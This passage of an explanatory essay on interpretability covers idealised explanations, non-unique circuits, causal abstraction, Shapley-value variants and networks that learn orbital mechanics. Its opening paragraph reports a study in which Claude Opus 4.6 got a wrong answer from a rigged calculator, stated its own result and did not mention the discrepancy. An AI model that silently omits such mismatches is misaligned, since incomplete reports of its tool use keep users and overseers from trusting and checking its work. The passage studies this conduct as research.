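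Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then check in other ways. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers traced the features behind the answer and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, which supports this suggestion. The descriptions also referred to deception, which the researchers took to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The tracing gives much less support to that interpretation.

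## Whether an accurate explanation must be exact or unique

Scientists often explain things with statements that they know to be false. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to the amount of gas n and its temperature T (R is a constant). It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No real gas is like this, but the law still helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. If idealisations can explain gases, then an explanation of an AI system might also be false in places and still be a good one.

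### Idealisation or deception?

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses this point to defend methods such as LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a weighted sum of features. Critics say that these methods rationalise a model's decisions instead of explaining them. Fleisher reconstructs their argument as follows.

1. The imitation doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
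2. It sometimes gives a different answer from the original model.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So LIME and similar methods don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and thinks the second describes something unavoidable, because a simple model that always matched the complicated one would make the complicated one unnecessary. But the ideal gas law has both faults, so if it provides understanding, the third premise is false.

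Not every falsehood is an idealisation, so Fleisher lists three signs of one. It makes the explanation simpler. It flags something that makes no difference, usually by setting it to a blatantly false value such as zero. And it removes some real causes so that people can see the effect of others. Fleisher's example of the third sign is a model of vampire bats, which feed members of their group whose hunts fail. To show how this habit could evolve, biologists imagine an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually and interact in pairs. Chance and sexual reproduction affect real bats, but leaving them out makes it easier to see that sharing food is beneficial in the long run.

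Fleisher says LIME's explanations show all three signs. They are short, they give unimportant features a weight of zero, and they consider only small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant could plausibly make.

These signs are weak evidence, though, because LIME would produce an equally short and focused explanation if it wrongly gave an important feature a weight of zero. Fleisher says that an explanation must also predict well, and concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter most. Fleisher concludes only that nothing in principle stops such methods from providing understanding.

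Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, wants tests that an explanation could fail. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution shows why. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the Dutch health institute had to revise the model. The ideal gas law doesn't have this problem at low pressure and high temperature, because adding correction terms for the interactions between molecules hardly changes the result. On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens, an explanation may distort only what makes no difference. This is stricter than Fleisher's third sign, which allows the bat model to leave out real causes.

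Sullivan's framework asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealisation it uses, which tests that kind has to pass, and whether users understand its limits. Two of the possible tests are

- map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x
- elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant

where b is the original model, e is the explanation and X is the full set of features in one input. The map test requires the explanation to give the same answers as the model. The elimination test requires the model's answer to stay the same when we remove whatever the explanation calls irrelevant.

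LIME and SHAP fail the map test. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test. But other researchers had found ways to keep the most important feature out of LIME and SHAP explanations, which suggests that neither method would pass that test reliably.

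The map test seems too strict for LIME, which only tries to imitate a model near one input. The elimination test is fairer but harder than it looks. Suppose an explanation of Ana's refused loan cites her missed payment and treats her income as irrelevant. We can only remove her income by replacing it with another number. With £45,000 she would score 25 and still be refused, but with £60,000 she would score 40 and get the loan. So the test's result depends on the replacement, as it did when researchers tested heat maps by deleting pixels.

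Sullivan is more convincing about purpose. A bank can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, even if the main reason for the refusal was the applicant's gender. This may be a reasonable simplification as advice, since the applicant can't act on the main reason, but it is deceptive as an explanation of the decision. People's purposes therefore help determine which falsehoods are acceptable, as a version of the weak claim holds, but they don't determine whether gender was the main reason for the refusal.

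### Choosing a level of precision

If an explanation can leave things out, someone has to decide how much. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and he describes two absurd extremes to support this.

One extreme is a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words. This table accounts for almost all the improvement in prediction error between an untrained network and a language model with 80 billion weights. Yet it predicts text worse than even a very small language model, so it clearly doesn't explain the large one. The other extreme is an explanation that covers every accident of the network's training, such as its random starting weights and the order of its examples, and every part of the network that memorises a single training example. Vaintrob thinks any useful explanation has to ignore most of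 these details.

There is no obvious place to stop in between. Explaining only what helps the network with new data would exclude most memorisation of single examples, but it would still include some details that seem unimportant. If fans of an obscure story have posted the same quotation a few dozen times, a part of the network that memorises it will help whenever the quotation turns up in new text, yet that part seems much less important than one that deals with Paris. Vaintrob suggests explicitly choosing a level of prediction error, finding an earlier version of the network from training that has this error, and checking whether the explanation holds for that version.

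Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that precision also needs a measure. The choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank for loans and 50 of them have missed a payment. The explanation "the program approves anyone who earns at least £30,000" is correct for the other 950, so it gets at least 95% of the decisions right. But all its errors concern people who missed a payment, including Ana. The explanation scores well if we count all decisions equally, but may score very badly if we count only the people whom the penalty affects.

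### 45,543 explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may meet the same standard of evidence, even for the same goal. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended the term to explanations and tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

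Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output. To explain the network, researchers can look for a circuit first and then work out what it does, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits. They listed every possible circuit, removed the rest of the network, and calculated

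circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs for which the circuit gives the same output as the whole network)

They found 85 circuits with zero error. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a simple logical operation, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one is). A label was valid if the unit's activity always matched it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543.

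A unit can have more than one label. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activity above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only activity above 1 as "on".

Next, they started with algorithms. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". Both give the right output through different intermediate steps. To find out whether a network follows the first algorithm, researchers look for causal alignment, which means that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Suppose they think a certain unit represents the step "A and B". They run the network with A = 1 and B = 0, but give this unit the activity it has when both inputs are 1. In the algorithm, the same change would turn the output from 1 to 0, so the network's output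 should change from 1 to 0 too. The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy. Each algorithm had several such mappings, so the test didn't show which algorithm the network follows or where in the network it does so.

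Larger networks had more explanations. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

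These results are strong evidence that the tests don't identify a unique explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanations contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, the two labels for the adding unit can belong to incompatible explanations, even though both follow from the fact that the unit adds its inputs. Similarly, each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR on its own without contradicting the others. A contradiction arises only if someone says that the network computes XOR through one of these circuits and no other. Circuit error can't test that claim, because it is calculated with everything outside the circuit removed.

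### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but two studies from 2026 looked for alternative circuits without a full list. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after seeing A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran each extraction three times, with different words each time. Their program removed a connection from the model if replacing the signal it carried hardly changed the output.

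The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Circuits for rare words were also larger in four of the five models. A researcher who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words might easily conclude that the model copies the two kinds of word by different methods.

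Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this conclusion by moving connections between circuits. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The added connections helped in other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model, whereas connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. Only 1% to 2% of the added connections appeared in all three extractions, so the search probably picked most of them by chance. A core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

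The tests could have found a real difference. When the researchers trained small models to follow one cue by copying from the prompt and another by recalling a memorised answer, the same procedure correctly found different circuits with different functions. But the study didn't look at features inside a component or at separate word positions, so it could have missed differences in how the models treat rare words.

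This makes the counts from small networks less alarming. Many of the 85 XOR circuits could also be different subsets of one mechanism with redundant parts, although nobody has run the same tests on them.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked whether every neuron (a single unit in a network) is necessary in a group whose removal changes a model's answer. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire inspired the study. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after the researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz tested new groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

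Each question in the main experiment required two steps, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* and then answering a question about that character. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, then copied the activity of 12 chosen neurons into its run on the full question. This usually made the model favor the answer to the first step ("Simba") over the right answer ("Scar"), while copying the activity of 12 random neurons never did.

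| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preference | Fewest neurons needed | Of these questions, those with two non-overlapping groups that each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

So the full group was rarely necessary, and on 17 of 28 questions two entirely separate groups could each change the preference. Separate groups were more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it had strongly preferred it (4 of 13). Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cutoff between slight and strong preference was chosen after some of the results had been seen.

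The separate groups are consistent with each other. Yavuz also found that the neurons' effects roughly added up, so one simple account covers all the groups. Each neuron pushes the model a little towards "Simba", and any set with a large enough combined effect changes the model's preference. Similarly, Ana would have got her loan if she had paid on time, or if she had earned £10,000 more, and both statements follow from the same rule.

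An earlier experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on such demonstrations. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had no such effect. But replacing their activity with activity recorded on questions about *other* capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons were doing nearly the same thing on every question. The model depended on them, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Labelling them "Paris neurons" would have been false, even though the label would have passed the usual check of setting the neurons to zero.

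### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind swapping tests. Under this theory, a network carries out an algorithm if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that every change to one matches a change to the other. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which build each of the algorithm's variables from weighted sums of unit activity, but the theory doesn't require them to be linear.

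Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction and under fairly mild assumptions, *any* network matches *any* algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity inside the network. The activity then contains enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can compute from it whatever the algorithm needs. In the same way, a codebook written for the purpose can turn any text into any message.

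They also showed this in practice with untrained language models, whose weights were random. These models couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Yet with a flexible enough translation, the models matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps.

Linear translations avoid this result, but Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, so researchers who allow only linear translations may miss real structure. If they allow any translation, they will find whatever they look for, and there is no agreement on which non-linear translations to allow.

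Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training went on, a perfect match needed a less and less complicated translation. This difference between trained and untrained networks doesn't depend on which of them anyone wants to explain. So although the person who picks the translation seems to decide which algorithm the network carries out, this is weaker support for the strong claim than it may appear. A more careful statement would name both the algorithm and the kind of translation that makes it fit. Once people choose which kind of translation to allow, whether one of that kind exists depends on the network.

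### Can a stricter standard leave one explanation?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could require an explanation to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This would rule out many of the 85 circuits, which passed their test without any explanation of what the rest of the network was doing. Méloux and colleagues hoped that causal abstraction would provide such a standard, but Sutter and colleagues later proved that it can't do so without a limit on translations.

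Researchers could also prefer explanations with virtues such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. It is also unclear whether the algorithm or its translation should be simple, since simplifying one may complicate the other. Vaintrob mentions three ways to judge an explanation at a given level of precision: how briefly it can be stated, how well it divides into separate parts, and how easily people understand it. Only the last depends on a human audience, and the three may favour different explanations.

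Simplicity is evidence of accuracy only if networks are simple inside, and they may be simple only in some places. Vaintrob argues that networks have spare capacity and can use it to memorise individual examples, so the true account of some outputs could be a long list of special cases.

A third response is to stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes. If two groups of neurons can each stop a model from giving a dangerous answer, an engineer can use either, but should know about both, because blocking one route to an answer may leave another open.

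Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds with conflicting assumptions. If LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual explanation all identify the same feature, their agreement is less likely to result from a flaw in one method. Sullivan admits that nobody has a good rule for combining them when they disagree, and that several explanations at once can confuse users.

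### Different levels and real contradictions

Williams and colleagues go further and reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition", a uniquely correct division of a network into parts. They think this search makes some findings look like failures when they aren't. For example, sparse autoencoders divide a network's activity into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose, and researchers worry about which division is real. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Understanding a complex system often takes several models with different aims, a view philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

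This is a good answer to the worry about autoencoders. A broad feature for dogs and a set of narrow features for breeds can both describe the same activity correctly, just as "the neuron fired" and "its ion channels opened" can both be true. Williams and colleagues also say we should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors a unique structure. But a division will support intervention reliably only if it gets some of the network's causes right, so facts about the network can still rule out bad explanations under their pluralism. Compatible accounts at different levels support only the weak claim.

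Pluralism answers Méloux and colleagues less well, because they kept the goal and the method of simplification the same to exclude differences of level. If one researcher says that a certain unit in the XOR network serves only to represent "A and B", and another says that it serves only to represent "A without B", they can't both be right, because they are describing the same unit at the same level of detail.

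If a further experiment could decide between the researchers' explanations, the earlier tests were too weak and at least one of the researchers was wrong all along. That counts against the strong claim, because neither the researchers' interests nor their field's standards made the mistaken explanation true. The "Paris neurons" would be a mistake of this kind, since they passed the usual test but failed a better one.

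The case is harder when no experiment could ever decide between two accounts. In physics, a realist can say that one of two rival theories is still true because of something nobody can observe, but nothing in a network is unobservable in that way. The two accounts may be the same account in different notation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which seem to describe different things but make identical predictions. Or the network may have no single algorithm at that level of description, in which case the researchers were wrong to add "only".

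This last possibility is the closest the evidence on uniqueness comes to supporting the strong claim, but it isn't enough. If a network fits two algorithms equally well, a research community's preference for one doesn't make the other wrong, and it would be more accurate to say that the network fits both.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a network's ur-explanation, the idealised account of its behaviour, is unique. A complete record of the network's activity is unique, but shorter accounts leave things out, and many different ones can get a perfect score on the tests researchers now use.

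## When an explanation of a model is true of the world

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be false about the world, as "asthma lowers the risk of death" was for the pneumonia models. People who use feature attributions face this problem when they choose between the two common ways to calculate them. One shows what a particular model does with its inputs, and the other also reflects how the inputs are correlated in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither is better in general.

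### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Both calculations produce Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. If the players join one at a time, each gets credit for the increase in winnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this increase over every possible joining order.

For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

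φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the prediction we expect if we know only the features in S. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction.

The difficulty lies in v(S). A model that needs height and weight can't make a prediction from height alone, so we have to fill in some weights and average the results. Suppose we know that a person is two metres tall. The interventional method fills in the weights of people of every height, including some who weigh 45 kilograms. The observational method fills in only the weights of people who are about two metres tall. In symbols, the observational method uses

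v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the average output of the model f among cases that match this one on the features in S.

Critics object that the interventional method tests the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, and that the observational method can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. "Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, not to changing anything in the world.

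### Two genes and a drug

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Let X1 and X2 be the activity of two genes in a tumour, and let Y be the tumour's response to a drug. X1 and X2 have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In this world,

Y = 2.5·X2 + noise

X1 = 0.8·X2 + noise

Gene 2 drives both the response and the activity of gene 1, while gene 1 has no effect on the response. Now suppose that a team trains a model on gene 1 alone. Gene 1 is still a good clue, because its correlation with gene 2 is 0.8. If the noise follows a normal distribution, tumours with X1 = 1 have an average X2 of 0.8, and so an average response of 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. The model therefore learns

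f = 2·X1

For a tumour with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, the model predicts 2. Its average prediction is 0, so there are 2 units of credit to divide.

Under the interventional method, learning that X1 = 1 raises the expected prediction by 2, whether or not we already know X2. Learning X2 changes nothing, because the model doesn't use X2 and the method ignores its correlation with X1. The values are therefore (2, 0). Chen and colleagues give a shortcut for any linear model: subtract a feature's average from its value, then multiply by the feature's weight. Here that gives 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 for X1 and 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 for X2.

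The observational method needs four expected predictions:

- if we know nothing, 0
- if we know that X1 = 1, 2
- if we know that X2 = 1, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, because such tumours have an average X1 of 0.8
- if we know both, 2

If X1 comes first, X1 gets 2 and X2 gets 0. If X2 comes first, X2 gets 1.6 and X1 gets the remaining 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives X1 a value of (2 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 1.2 and X2 a value of (0 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8.

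The equations for the world give the causal effects. A treatment that raised X1 by one unit and left everything else alone would not change Y, while one that raised X2 by one unit would raise Y by 2.5.

| Calculation | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional values | 2 | 0 | How does the model use each input? |
| Observational values | 1.2 | 0.8 | How much does knowing each gene's activity help us anticipate the model's prediction? |
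| Causal effects per unit | 0 | 2.5 | What would happen to the response if we changed the gene's activity? |

So an attribution can be true to the data without being true of causes. The observational values at least assign some credit to gene 2, but they assign more to gene 1, which has no causal effect.

No calculation from the data and the model can show whether gene 1 has a large effect on the response or none. Suppose instead that gene 1 drives gene 2, so that X2 = 0.8·X1 + noise, and that gene 2 drives the response as before. With normally distributed noise, the data would look exactly the same, so the team would train the same model and get the same Shapley values of both kinds. But raising X1 by one unit would now raise X2 by 0.8 and the response by 2.

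### Which values to use

Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of values on two problems. For the first, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They conclude that an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs values that are true to the model.

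That seems right, although the definition almost guarantees the result. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. The test also concerns only the prediction, and someone who closes a few bank accounts to get a better score may be no more likely to repay the loan.

The second problem used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

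The invented tumour suggests why. Interventional values give no credit to gene 2, the gene that matters, so a biologist who relied on them would never test it. Observational values put both genes on the list, though in the wrong order, and a laboratory experiment could then show which one matters. Observational values are useful here for choosing experiments, even though they don't measure effects.

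Chen and colleagues got similar results by changing the model instead. They trained an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, and found that its interventional values did about as well as the lasso's observational values. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the observational calculation had taken six hours on a laptop.

Observational values can also reveal a feature that the model uses indirectly. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with other features, such as waist circumference. A bank that had removed a protected characteristic from its model could take a similar result as a warning that other features were acting as proxies for it, but not as evidence that the model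 used the characteristic itself.

The choice is harder when outsiders can't run a company's model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, present a program that estimates Shapley values from only a table of inputs and predictions. They point out that different models can make identical predictions and still have different Shapley values, so the program can't recover the values for the actual model. It is designed to produce values that are true to the data, based on the many artificial datasets and models used to train it. In tests, it performed about as well as methods that learn from two to ten correct explanations.

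Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest that this could help people who have been refused a loan and regulators who want to audit a bank. But both groups are asking about the bank's own model, and the program's answer is a guess about what a typical model would do with such data. It could be badly wrong about a bank with an unusual model, which may be the kind of bank a regulator is looking for.

### Getting from the model to the world

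Freiesleben and colleagues give five steps for using a model to learn about the world:

1. State a question about the world in mathematical terms.
2. Check that the best possible model could answer it.
3. Find a calculation that turns a model into an answer, such that a small error in the model causes only a small error in the answer.
4. Carry out the calculation on realistic data.
5. Estimate how wrong the answer could be.

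The second step rules out the most questions. If researchers train a model to minimise its squared error, the best possible prediction for an input x is the average outcome among cases with that input:

best prediction for x = E[Y | X = x]

A trained network can only approximate these averages, so it can help with questions whose answers follow from them, perhaps together with information about how common each combination of features is.

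Laura, the imaginary researcher who trained a network to predict mathematics grades, wants to know what grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese. She could work this out from the best possible model. Her network also uses other attributes, so for each Portuguese grade she averages its predictions over the students who have that grade. She doesn't combine a low Portuguese grade with the attributes of students who did well, because there may be no students with that combination. An auditor might still want to know what the network predicts for an impossible student, but Laura couldn't learn anything about real students from that prediction.

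To get enough students at each grade, Laura adds copies of the data in which she shifts the Portuguese grades by up to three points. She justifies the shifts by pointing out that performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. The expected mathematics grade rises mainly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17. She can be confident about this range, but not about the grades outside it, which few students received. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, not the averaging. Her confidence intervals also assume that the training procedure would be right on average over many possible training sets, which she cannot test.

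Even a perfect answer to Laura's question would describe only an association. If she wanted to know whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' mathematics, she would need more than the network, because different causes can produce the same data. Freiesleben and colleagues list some exceptions. A model can reveal causes if its features cause the outcome and don't influence one another, or if the training data include experiments that changed the features and the training method makes use of this.

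Another exception arises when researchers know enough about the causes to choose the right features. Suppose a team trains a model on both genes and it learns f = 2.5·X2, which gives gene 1 no weight. If gene 2 drives gene 1, this matches gene 1's true effect. But if gene 1 drives gene 2, the zero weight leaves out a real effect, because gene 1 acts on the response through gene 2. So the team has to know which gene drives the other before it can interpret the weights.

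That knowledge has to come from outside the model. Freiesleben and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Sullivan that people can learn about the world from machine learning as long as they can assess "link uncertainty", or uncertainty about how the model relates to the phenomenon. The model f = 2·X1 supports Sullivan's emphasis on the link, because it is fully transparent yet gives the wrong impression of which gene matters. An experiment that changed the activity of gene 2 would do more to correct that impression than further study of the equation.

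### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Suppose now that X1 and X2 are equal in every tumour the team has measured. These three models then make identical predictions for all of them:

| Model | Interventional values at X1 = X2 = 1 | Observational values |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5·X1 | (2.5, 0) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| 2.5·X2 | (0, 2.5) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| 1.25·X1 + 1.25·X2 | (1.25, 1.25) | (1.25, 1.25) |

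Testing accuracy on such tumours can't show that one model is better than the others. The interventional values are correct for each model, but they contradict each other as claims about the genes. The observational values avoid the contradiction because they don't depend on which model the team trained, but they also don't show which gene matters.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Here the models themselves differ, and each may have a clear explanation, whereas the rival circuits were competing explanations of a single network.

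Training many models and reporting only what they agree on protects against the accidents of one training run. Laura's confidence intervals do something similar, since they take into account that networks with similar accuracy produced different curves. Neither method protects against a fault that all the models share. A hundred models trained only on gene 1 would all rely on gene 1. To find out which gene matters, the team would need tumours in which the two genes differ, or an experiment that makes them differ.

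### A network that yielded Newton's law

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to extract a law of nature from a network, choosing a known law so that they could check the result. They used NASA data giving the positions and velocities of 31 bodies in the solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years of data and tested it on the last three.

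Their network considered each of the 465 pairs of bodies separately. For each pair, a component of the network took the displacement between the bodies, along with one learned number per body, and produced a vector. The model then calculated

acceleration of a body = sum of the vectors acting on it ÷ its learned number

This is Newton's second law, F = ma, with the vectors as forces and the learned numbers as masses. Lemos and colleagues also required the two vectors in each pair to be equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

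After training, Lemos and colleagues described the force component using symbolic regression, a search for formulas that are both accurate and simple. The search tested over a hundred million formulas. The best-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to both masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance. The learned masses were wrong by about 9.1% on average. When they replaced the force component with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to about 1.6%.

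The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, so it was a slightly inaccurate description of the network and a more accurate one of the solar system. Searching for simple formulas removed some of the network's errors because gravity follows a simple law. In the leukaemia experiment, however, the lasso's bias towards using few genes made it harder to find the ones that mattered.

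Some masses stayed uncertain because a planet's own orbit contains almost no information about its mass. Gravity accelerates heavy and light bodies equally, so a planet's mass shows up only in its pull on other bodies. The network poorly estimated the masses of Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

Lemos and colleagues say their method worked only because they supplied Newton's second and third laws and other prior knowledge. They also chose coordinates and scales that made learning easier. Their experiment shows that a network can learn the right force law when its designers have already built in how forces act.

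### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a network much less help, building in nothing about forces or masses. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, with up to ten planets around each star, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

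To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues studied how it adapted to new tasks. They reasoned that a model that had learned the mechanics should need only a few examples to learn about forces. They first trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. Next, they trained it on the sizes of forces in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to describe its predictions for five different samples. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

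F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which doesn't even mention distance. As a check on the procedure, they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used different rules for different slices of the data. The strange formulas are good evidence that its force predictions follow no single simple law, but much weaker evidence about which rules it does follow, because symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no good one exists.

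The comparison may also have been unfair to the transformer, but that can't fully explain the wrong formulas. The simple program was given the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from orbits that contained little information about them, as Lemos and colleagues had found with Mercury. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong formula.

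| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One real solar system, 31 bodies | 10 million simulated sequences |
| Built in | Newton's second and third laws, one learned mass per body | No mechanics |
| Task in training | Predict accelerations | Predict the next positions |
| Where they looked for the law | In the component that calculates forces | In force predictions after further training |
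| Result | Newton's law of gravitation | A different wrong formula for each sample |

The two results are compatible. Lemos and colleagues showed that a network designed around forces can learn the right formula for them, and Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can predict orbits very accurately without becoming good at predicting forces.

### Ellipses or forces

Predicting an orbit doesn't require calculating forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In the main simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the planets don't disturb each other, so a network could predict their orbits by learning about ellipses. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether networks do this.

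Liu and colleagues first looked for a fault in the earlier transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and an untrained network treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the transformer's internal map of the bins was poor, and Liu and colleagues could read the coordinates from it with an R² of only about 0.86. They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors.

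Liu and colleagues then varied how many recent positions a network could see and used linear probes to find out what they could read from its internal activity.

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force on the planet | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given two positions can estimate the planet's velocity, and then needs only the acceleration to work out the next position. If it is given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The networks given more positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

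Whether a network came to represent forces or ellipses depended on a design choice. Both descriptions are true of the orbits, but only the law of gravitation can be used to work out what would happen if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces will perform better in unfamiliar situations. Their probes show only that a network contains the information, not that the network uses it, and a researcher has to know what to look for before choosing a probe.

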